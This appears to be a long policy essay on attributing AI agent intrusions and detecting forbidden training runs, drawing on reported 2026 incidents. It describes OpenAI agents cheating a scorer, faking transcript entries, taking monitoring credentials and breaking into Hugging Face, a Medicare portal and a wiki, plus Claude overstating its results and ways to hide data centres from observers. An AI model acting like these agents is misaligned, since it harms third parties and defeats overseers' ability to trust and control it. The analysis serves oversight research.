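OpenAI's software had detected the activity, and its staff had linked it to the right test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but they did not recognise that it called for a halt. An intelligence agency watching a foreign laboratory would have to make the same judgement with far less information.

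OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. It claims its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the system on an incident it already understood, and the alert of 27 June had also reached people who could have acted on it.

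A new rule about responding to alerts may matter more. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This leads to more false alarms but fewer misses. A company can tolerate that when a false alarm means losing some hours of testing. But a state that applied the same rule to sabotage would sometimes attack a harmless project because it had run out of time to check.

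### How two sets of records identified the attacker

Hugging Face later published a forensic timeline covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face drew on its own logs and on logs that the agents had left on a machine they had taken over as a base, which belonged to a customer of another company. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs while driving the intruders out.

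The OpenAI server name in this evidence was a weak clue on its own. Intruders often work through computers they have already broken into, as these agents did, so OpenAI could have been another victim. The credentials were much stronger evidence, because the ones OpenAI had found in its agents' files matched those Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken.

The match depended on the responsible party investigating itself, contacting the victim and answering honestly. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service would have done none of this, and Hugging Face would have had only a server name, a storage account and a police report. The police might have traced the account with help from the company that hosted it, but probably not within a week.

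Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For five days after Hugging Face's announcement, the public evidence was consistent with either a state operation or an accident. Under MAIM, an intrusion by an agent that escaped from a test could be mistaken for deliberate espionage or sabotage. The developer's records might prove that it was an accident, but the victim's government would have little reason to trust them.

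### What only OpenAI's records could show

Hugging Face could see commands arriving from many short-lived machines, but not the message board or the agents' reasoning. OpenAI gave access to both to three outside researchers, who wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

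In six days at OpenAI's offices, they examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task. OpenAI's figures support this. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

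The internal records also changed the account of why the agents attacked. Hugging Face had inferred from their actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report likewise describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The difference would matter a great deal to anyone enforcing a red line that depends on purpose, such as one around automated AI research, but even a detailed list of commands left the agents' purpose open to dispute.

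The investigation had a narrow scope. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published and the seventh added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the attack on its own systems, and it could remove non-public information from the published version. Fortune (2026) pointed out these limits, and the American senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive of reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. The researchers credit OpenAI with supplying more data when they asked. They are less confident about their own reading of the data, because the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that took some time to catch.

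The agents had also faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes the researchers found were small trials and easy to spot. By 19 July, however, agents had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but cannot rule it out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An inspector who relied on a laboratory's logs would therefore want copies stored where neither the laboratory's staff nor its agents could change them.

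### Intrusions that took months to come out

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way past the restriction. It read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server, but OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records.

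Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the Australian Medicare intrusion during a wide review of its models' behaviour, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August.

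OpenAI told the Australian government about the intrusion on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI learned of the intrusion after about 55 days and took about 29 more to report it. It attributed the second delay to checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent its notice to a public inbox for security tips, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

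By then, the portal had been open to the same intrusion for 89 days. No one had spotted anything until Services Australia knew what to look for and its staff checked OpenAI's description against their logs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that investigators would ask why government systems had not detected the breach.

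In another case, the traces were conspicuous but did not show who was running the agents. OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Its moderators began deleting the pages in June, and an agent then pointed the others to a backup page. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The researchers also found that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. Fortune reports that they inferred from this that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI knew the agents were its own well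 before the public did.

Other developers had similar cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) put the number of victims at three and reported that the tests had been misconfigured. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini AI had carried out an intrusion in May. OpenAI has also described a break-in during tests by Irregular, an outside security company. A configuration mistake gave the model internet access, and it entered a website through a basic weakness. Irregular told OpenAI that related incidents in the same testing environment had involved other laboratories.

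| Incident | Act | Discovery | Discovered by | Disclosure | Time from act to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: the intrusion | 11–13 July 2026 | By 13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face: OpenAI's role | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | 21 July | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 or 12 August | OpenAI | 10 September to the government, 24 September to the public | 84 and 98 days |
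| DSEwiki | By June 2026 | June (the posts), by September (their source) | Moderators, then outside researchers | 4 September | More than 2 months |
| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July | — | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini | May 2026 | By September | — | September | 3 to 5 months |

The true delays are probably longer than the table suggests, because it includes only intrusions that someone found and disclosed. If an agent broke into a system in the spring and nobody has noticed yet, that delay would already be longer than most in the table. The most damaging intrusions are also the most likely to come to light early. Hugging Face had an attacker moving through its production systems, whereas the Medicare agent did little that would disturb anyone.

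Delays like these rule out deterrence by denial, but punishment can still deter when it comes later. An 84-day delay would not prevent a fine, as long as the logs still exist and OpenAI is still the same company that ran the agent. Outsiders also have a better chance of detecting intrusions than training runs, because an intruder has to access someone else's computers, while a developer can train a model entirely on its own computers.

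### When a customer is the attacker

In these cases the developer was running the agents. When a customer uses a model to attack someone, the developer may still hold the best record, because the model runs on servers the developer owns or rents. Each request arrives through an account, and the servers can log the request, the reply, the time and the source network address.

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its accounts and discovered an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. The operators had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a few of them. They told the model that it was doing defensive work for a legitimate security company. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a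 handful of decisions. The company investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts, and informed victims and the authorities. It described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

Anthropic stated with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It may well be right, because a developer can see which accounts worked together, when their users were active and what they asked for, and victims can confirm that the attacks took place. But the public report names no victims and gives no network addresses or other technical identifiers that outsiders could use to test the link to China. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, and others criticised the report for giving defenders nothing they could act on.

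Critics also questioned how independent the AI had been. Anthropic itself reported that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. This doubt does not affect the attribution, since a state could have run the campaign whether the AI did most of the work or half of it. The missing evidence matters more, because without it other governments have to take the company's word. But publishing it might teach attackers how Anthropic had caught them. The United States faced the same difficulty after it bombed the plant in Sudan.

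Anthropic's response was also limited, because operators whose account is banned can open another or go to a different company. OpenAI noted in a February 2026 report on misuse that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, and gave the example of a Chinese influence operator. Each developer then sees only the part of the operation that ran on its own service, and that part may look innocent.

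Some operations leave the model's developer no record. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files that make it work, and anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. No request goes back to the developer, so it has no account to inspect or ban. It may know that thousands of people have downloaded the files, but not what any of them did afterwards. A thief who copied a closed model's files could use them just as privately. If the attacker rents computers, the rental firm will have billing details and perhaps some network records, but it doesn't usually inspect what its customers run.

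Hugging Face relied on this privacy when it investigated the July attack. It first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. At the time, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have held transcripts that explained the attack, and investigators would have had only the victim's logs and whatever the attacker had left on other people's computers.

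### What followed, and who could have been deterred

A record can deter an actor only if someone reads it, can trace it to that actor and can respond in a way the actor would want to avoid. No one read the Australian logs for months. People read the posts on the German wiki but did not know where they came from. On 27 June OpenAI's staff read a record and knew which test was responsible, but did not use the response available to them.

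All three conditions held after the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders have so far responded mostly with demands for information. CyberScoop reports that fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry in September. Australia set up a task force to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. OpenAI imposed the most immediate consequences on itself. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model that had led the attack, and it delayed its next major release.

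Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who the intruder was. Once it knew, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asks why prosecutors do not charge OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988 as an experiment and that spread out of control. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the appeal court that upheld Morris's conviction held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter computers without permission, though not that he intended the damage. Morris wrote his program to enter computers that way, whereas OpenAI's staff built a test that the agents were not supposed to escape.

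The transcripts contain some evidence that the agents themselves could be deterred. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that served as proof of a solved task. They could have submitted these and passed, but Wijk and colleagues found that they held back because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a code illegitimately. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

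The expectation of detection was enough to discourage the simplest form of cheating, but the agents then turned to faking transcripts and deceiving the scorer rather than going back to honest work. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. A human offender who fears detection may also turn to concealment, but he can usually give up the crime and keep what he already has. An agent with an impossible task and no reward for stopping has little to gain from obedience. A failing score seems to have been the only penalty that mattered to the agents, and a fine or a prison sentence would not deter an agent unless its developer had trained it to care about one.

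OpenAI had much more direct ways of influencing the models. Its investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results in unintended ways, which made such behaviour more common. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI also found that the software and instructions it uses in its commercial products could reduce the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI measured this itself, on the kind of test that had just embarrassed it, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. But the result suggests that the developer made the important choices.

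A threat can influence those choices even though nobody chooses to have an accident. Suppose a developer can spend 10 on better monitoring that would lower the chance of an intrusion from 20 to 5 per cent. If every intrusion were detected and carried the same penalty, the monitoring would save the developer 15 per cent of that penalty on average, so it would be worth buying once the penalty exceeded about 67. If only half of intrusions were detected, the penalty would have to exceed about 133. Becker's trade-off between the probability and severity of punishment therefore applies to carelessness as well as to crime.

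However, the developer is often the one who reveals the intrusion. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and could have kept quiet. If outsiders would discover one in five concealed intrusions, a developer would face a smaller penalty on average by staying silent, unless the penalty for a concealed intrusion were more than five times the penalty for a reported one. A developer could also decide not to search. Wijk and colleagues faced a similar problem while writing their report. They knew that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators after the next incident. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

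## What a training run shows to outsiders

Outsiders who suspect a forbidden training run usually have no victim's logs to check, so they must rely on external traces. They may want to know whether a data centre exists, is running and is training a model, and whether that model is dangerous. Today's evidence is good at showing whether large sites exist, fair at showing whether they are running, and poor at showing what they compute.

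### Finding the building

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers usually first learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media posts, and then look for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes they find a site by luck. While looking for one of Meta's data centres in an Ohio business park, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

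Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre usually has cooling units with large fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the cooling system can remove, and so how much power the computers can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. One megawatt can power about 900 American homes.

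The estimate can go badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Permits help catch such errors. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may give the number of generators, the address and the owner. But not every local government publishes permits, and builders change their plans.

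The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that has long analysed satellite images of nuclear sites, examined how far such images can check what companies claim. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced the project in October 2024, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The analyst compared the company's statements with satellite images from May 2024 to November 2025, some of which were free and showed ten metres per pixel.

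Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. As the analyst acknowledges, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025. In April it said an initial phase would be complete in December 2026, which fits the images much better.

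Khazna wanted to attract customers, and it claimed to be further ahead than it was. A government hiding a project would understate its progress. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, the site contained little more than storage units and two fenced yards, and an observer could not have guessed its purpose from them.

The federation's other study covers Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's xAI had installed 200,000 AI chips. The analyst found three substations. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one of them, and because another was about the same size, the analyst inferred it could supply about as much. The utility's later statement that xAI would receive 300 MW in total supports this. Epoch's method of counting cooling equipment gave a range of 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the correct figure, but it would also fit a much smaller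 or larger cluster. The analyst had helped build Epoch's database, so the two organisations' work on Colossus is not fully independent.

According to the federation, xAI's permits at Colossus allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Outsiders had detected a violation, knew who was responsible and saw the company correct it. This worked because turbines stand in the open, where anyone with a good camera can count them, but aerial photographs can't show how many FLOP a training run uses.

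### Seeing whether it is running

A finished building may stand empty while its owner waits for chips or electricity. The federation considers satellite images better for following construction than operations, because a completed site changes little. Thermal images may help with following operations. The company SatVu launched a satellite on 30 March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across, which is fine enough to pick out parts of a data centre.

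Ordinary images can also contain useful clues, as Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows for a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. A satellite camera may record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears. Epoch concluded from these smears and the state of construction that the first building was running in June 2025, 20 months after workers began clearing the land. In March 2026 another building had its cooling towers, but Epoch saw no water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof. By 12 May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch counted the building as operational. The federation would give the cars little weight, since they show only that staff are probably present.

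The same methods worked on a site in a country that publishes much less than the United States, although Epoch AI also used company disclosures and local government notices. But the images do not show how heavily the computers are used. Epoch reports that average power use at the sites it tracks is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. A cloudy month can also leave an observer without usable images.

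Readings from the electricity supply would be more informative. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a government could obtain grid data through espionage and estimate the number of operations from a site's energy use. They expect this to reveal only large violations unless the measurements improve. The operator could also put the data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption would be hard to separate from the plant's own.

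### Telling training from other work

A data centre can change its purpose after years of operation. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Meta's Prometheus site began as a conventional data centre in 2017 and turned to advanced AI in early 2025. Its planned power rose from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW. New construction made the change visible. If Meta had only replaced the computers inside, an observer overhead might have noticed little.

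When thousands of AI chips train one model together, they tend to compute and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. A detailed record of the electricity supply might show this pattern, but an operator can smooth it with batteries or by giving idle chips pointless work. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that classifying work by power consumption would probably be difficult if a state were trying to deceive the observer. Measurements taken on the chips themselves offer more detail but require access to the facility.

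Other records help show what a developer could do. Customs data may show a surge in imports of AI chips, and banks may notice large payments to chip suppliers. Job advertisements can show that a company is hiring people who know how to run training on thousands of chips. None of these records shows when a run takes place or what it involves. Outsiders may not even know who is using the computers, because developers rent them from other companies under secret contracts. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, so a state that sabotaged the site to punish SpaceXAI would have interrupted Anthropic's work.

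Size at least narrows the possibilities. Suppose that an agreement forbids training runs above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer wants to complete one of that size in 100 days. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the computers must perform

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run needs about 145,000 chips. That speed is realistic for the H100, an Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit of comparison. It is about a fifth of the chip's theoretical maximum for 8-bit arithmetic, because developers do some calculations at higher precision and chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

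The run's power draw can be estimated from its number of chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. Colossus has 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At these rates, the run would draw between 174 and 218 MW, or roughly 200 MW.

A site built for such a run would be hard to miss, but it would no longer stand out. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives these estimates for November 2026, which count only the power available to the computers:

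| Site | Current capacity |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW |

Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028, compared with the average of about 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses. Epoch says its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

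Even if its chips were no more efficient than H100s, Colossus 2 could finish the forbidden run in about three weeks. Or the operator could use a fifth of the site for the run over 100 days while the rest served customers. The site would look much the same from above in both cases, so even repeated overhead photographs would not reveal the violation.

Capacity is more useful for ruling things out. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Horinger's chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, so at the same efficiency the whole site would need about 180 days for the example run. An observer could be fairly confident that Horinger alone had not completed the run in 100 days, but could not rule out a longer run or one that also used other sites.

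### The surprise over DeepSeek

To judge whether a model is dangerous, outsiders need to know what it can do. They can test the model if the developer releases it, and they can examine the methods and claimed results if the developer publishes a paper. Before either happens, they have little to go on except the amount of compute used in training, which is a rough guide at best. To learn more about an unreleased model, a foreign government would need an informant, stolen files or the developer's cooperation.

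The V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how little a data centre's size may reveal. According to its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China with slower links between chips. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Judging by the model's size and the amount of training text, the main run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1/150 of the compute in the example above. At the same power per chip as in that example, the cluster would have drawn about 3 MW.

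DeepSeek then trained V3's base version further to reason through problems step by step, and released the result as R1 in January 2025. The company later reported using 512 chips for this stage, for about 80 hours on R1 and 198 hours on an experimental predecessor. Those chips would have drawn less than 1 MW. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best released reasoning model on several tests of mathematics and programming. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, as investors wondered whether developers would still need so many chips.

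DeepSeek had hidden little. It had released a preview of a reasoning model in November, and it published the size of V3's cluster more than three weeks before R1 appeared. Many investors and officials had still not concluded that a Chinese company with this hardware could come so close to the American leaders. They were surprised mainly because they failed to recognise what the evidence meant, much as OpenAI failed to understand its own agents' message board, so better satellites would not have prevented the surprise.

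The reported figures cover only the final training run and leave out the additional compute DeepSeek needed for earlier research and failed experiments. A company's published account of its hardware may also be incomplete or false, and outsiders may have no good way to check. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses the company's computing infrastructure. It also considers whether another Chinese company, Meituan, could plausibly have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, as Meituan claims. Satellites should be able to observe a cluster of that size, yet analysts were still relying on a leak and a company's word to work out what Chinese developers could do.

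R1 roughly matched a system that Americans could already use, so it was not the kind of dangerous model that might provoke sabotage. But if a state had wanted to act before a rival completed such a model, satellites would have shown it very little, and it would have had only days to interrupt the final stage.

### Training that leaves less to see

Developers now get much of a model's ability from post-training, the training that follows the first long run on huge amounts of text. In one common form, the model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do when serving customers, so an outsider who could tell a conventional training run from commercial use might miss this stage.

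R1's post-training used very little compute, but other models may need much more. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had spent about as much compute on post-training as on the initial run. A developer pursuing the best possible model may need a large cluster for both stages. It is harder to detect a developer that starts from an existing model, perhaps one that someone else has published, and adds a dangerous ability with a few hundred chips.

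Distributed training also means that a forbidden run need not take place in a single building. Chips training a single model have to exchange enormous quantities of data, so developers prefer to keep them together. But Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 described training across several data centres linked by the company's own high-speed network. Researchers have also found ways to exchange data less often or in compressed form, so that slower connections are enough. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model whose post-training used computers scattered around the world.

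In 2026 Covenant-72B's developers went further and did the initial training of a 72-billion-parameter model over the ordinary internet, using about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the example run, so it does not show that the method works for the largest models. But a government could lay its own cables between a few well-equipped sites instead of depending on volunteers and the public internet.

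Scher and Thiergart imagine a state dividing a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. They argue that a state could easily afford this even if it made the run 30 per cent more expensive. If the 145,000-chip run in the example were also divided among 20 sites and needed 30 per cent more chips, each site would have about 9,400 chips and draw about 13 MW. Epoch's database generally includes American sites only if they will reach about 100 MW.

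Better algorithms reduce the requirement further. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. After two years at that rate, the example run would need about 16,000 chips and 22 MW. They also cite an estimate that chips perform 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year, which would reduce the power to about 9 MW over the same two years. Both estimates date from 2024 or earlier, and the trends may not continue, but even half that progress would make the run much too small for a search for giant sites to find.

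| Training | Chips | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at one site | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| The same run divided among 20 sites, at 30 per cent extra cost | 9,400 per site | 13 MW per site |
| The same ability two years later, with better algorithms but the same chips | 16,000 | 22 MW |
| DeepSeek's V3 | 2,048 | 3 MW |
| DeepSeek's R1, post-training only | 512 | Under 1 MW |

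The leading companies have been building larger computing sites. Epoch finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months since mid-2024. A developer that wants the most capable model still benefits from the biggest cluster it can get, because it can apply each improvement in algorithms there too. Outsiders who want to deter the leader of a race therefore have a large site to watch. A rule that forbids a fixed level of ability is much harder to enforce from outside, because each year developers can reach that level at more and smaller sites.

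### Could a state hide its data centres?

Supporters of MAIM are confident that outsiders can find the projects that matter. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post making their case, claims that the data centres of an American crash programme to build superintelligence "would be easy to detect and target". Hendrycks and Khoja likewise rely on the size and heat of such sites. *Are you secretly training AI?*, Cankaya's summary of a four-week student project, reaches a similar conclusion about large-scale training. Cankaya argues that a developer might mask its heat, power use or network traffic, but would find it harder to mask all three. The argument is theoretical, and Cankaya did not test it on a concealed site.

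Scher and Thiergart doubt that secret sites will be reliably detectable. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would use about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and there were already some 500 data centres in the world with more than 10 MW. A state could also use unusual power sources, such as naval reactors. The United States Navy alone has at least 100, each producing tens of megawatts or more. Wasil and colleagues add that a developer could put a site underground and pump its heat into a large body of water.

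The two sides have different violators in mind. Hendrycks and Khoja are thinking of a state that is racing to superintelligence and wants all the hardware it can get. Scher and Thiergart are thinking of a state that has signed an agreement and wants to exceed a limit without being caught. It can accept extra cost, older chips and a longer schedule. Both could be right, but their disagreement matters for MAIM because a threat of sabotage may make the first kind of state act more like the second. If one large site is likely to be attacked, a state has a reason to use 20 small ones instead, even without an agreement.

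Almost all the practical evidence comes from projects that nobody is hiding. Their owners announce them, apply for permits, negotiate with utilities and boast to investors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database of such projects in November 2025 with 13 sites, and it had 86 by the following September. It still covered only an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a plausible range from 30 to 79 per cent. Some of the missing capacity is in older or smaller sites that Epoch deliberately leaves out, so not all of the gap comes from failed searches. Intelligence agencies also have better sensors, intercepted messages and more money. But nobody outside the agencies knows how much they miss, and there is no public record of a test in which a government hid an AI cluster and others tried to find it.

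Some sites are hard to recognise even when no one is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. The federation warns that even very large sites may look too generic to identify unless the analyst already knows where to look. In China, a building often covers the substation that would be visible at an American site.

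Concealment would cost money, but perhaps not enough to discourage a government that expected the project to decide the balance of power. Epoch estimates the capital cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, so a 200 MW site would cost around $7.6 billion. If spreading the work raised that cost by 30 per cent, it would add about $2.3 billion. Underground halls and secret power supplies would add more.

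The larger risk for a secret project may be its people. A training run spread over 20 sites needs engineers, electricians and guards at each, and one informant can reveal what satellites have missed. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying informants, as the American securities regulator does. The regulator awarded $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. A closed state could make it dangerous for staff to contact foreigners, or keep them away from foreigners entirely.

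Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories can make advanced AI chips, whereas data centres are numerous and use most of their power for other kinds of computing. Monitors could record chips leaving the factory and later check their locations. This avoids many false alarms at ordinary data centres because monitors follow the equipment the rule covers. Scher and Thiergart still recommend watching large construction projects too.

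Tracking chips requires cooperation from the countries that make and own them, and someone would have to account for the millions already sold. A state acting alone could watch shipments of Nvidia chips through customs records and informants, but Horinger uses chips that Huawei designs in China. A rival that makes its own chips can move them from factory to data centre without crossing a border. Chip tracking therefore supports the case for an agreement with inspections more than the case for unilateral deterrence. States that rely on threats alone would have to search for the data centres instead.

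That search produces more false alarms when ordinary operators also hide what they are doing. A government may run classified networks at a site, or a company may want to keep a new customer secret. Speculation about land and electricity can also cause false alarms. GlobeSt describes "phantom data centers", whose promoters request electricity without firm plans to build, and an analyst who relied on power applications could mistake one for a large AI programme.

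### How an intrusion differs

Hugging Face had its own logs of the July break-in and a strong reason to read them. A developer training a model, by contrast, can keep all comparable records to itself. No other company has a copy, and nobody has suffered a loss that would prompt a search. The developer may do what the rule forbids while outsiders see no change in the building from the day before.

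Intrusions and large training runs also become visible at different times. Outsiders usually see nothing before an intrusion, because a few ordinary computers may be enough to carry it out, but they may find a detailed record of it afterwards. With a large training run, they may have a year or two to watch someone build the data centre, but they learn little when the run begins and may hear nothing more until the developer releases the model. Seeing construction early could help support a threat against building sites above a certain size, but it is much less useful for supporting a threat against a particular experiment in an existing building.

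Attribution can be easier for a data centre than for a cyber intrusion. A site worth billions of dollars has an owner on the land register, suppliers and a government that controls the territory, while an intruder can work through a stranger's machine. The observer may still misidentify the tenant and, if the run is distributed, may have found only one of 20 participants. A state can nevertheless stop the computation in a building it has found, but it can't work out which computers to shut down just by finding the victim of an intrusion.

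A model in training can sometimes contact systems outside its developer's control. On 20 September 2026, according to OpenAI, an agent in one of its training runs got around a network restriction and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and within days announced a wider pause in training and tool use for its most capable models. The incident was possible because the agent could use tools and a route to the internet remained open. Earlier training that only fed stored text to a model gave it no comparable way to reach outside systems.

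Such contact can leave a trace outside the developer, since the operator of an outside service may keep the time, network address and text of a query. But a few queries to a chatbot look much like any customer's, so the operator would have no particular reason to suspect that they came from a training run. It was OpenAI that recognised what had happened and made it public. A developer trying to keep a run secret could use simulated websites and physically disconnect the computers from the internet, which would prevent this sort of accident and leave no queries for outsiders to find.

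## Experiments in recognising training from chip measurements

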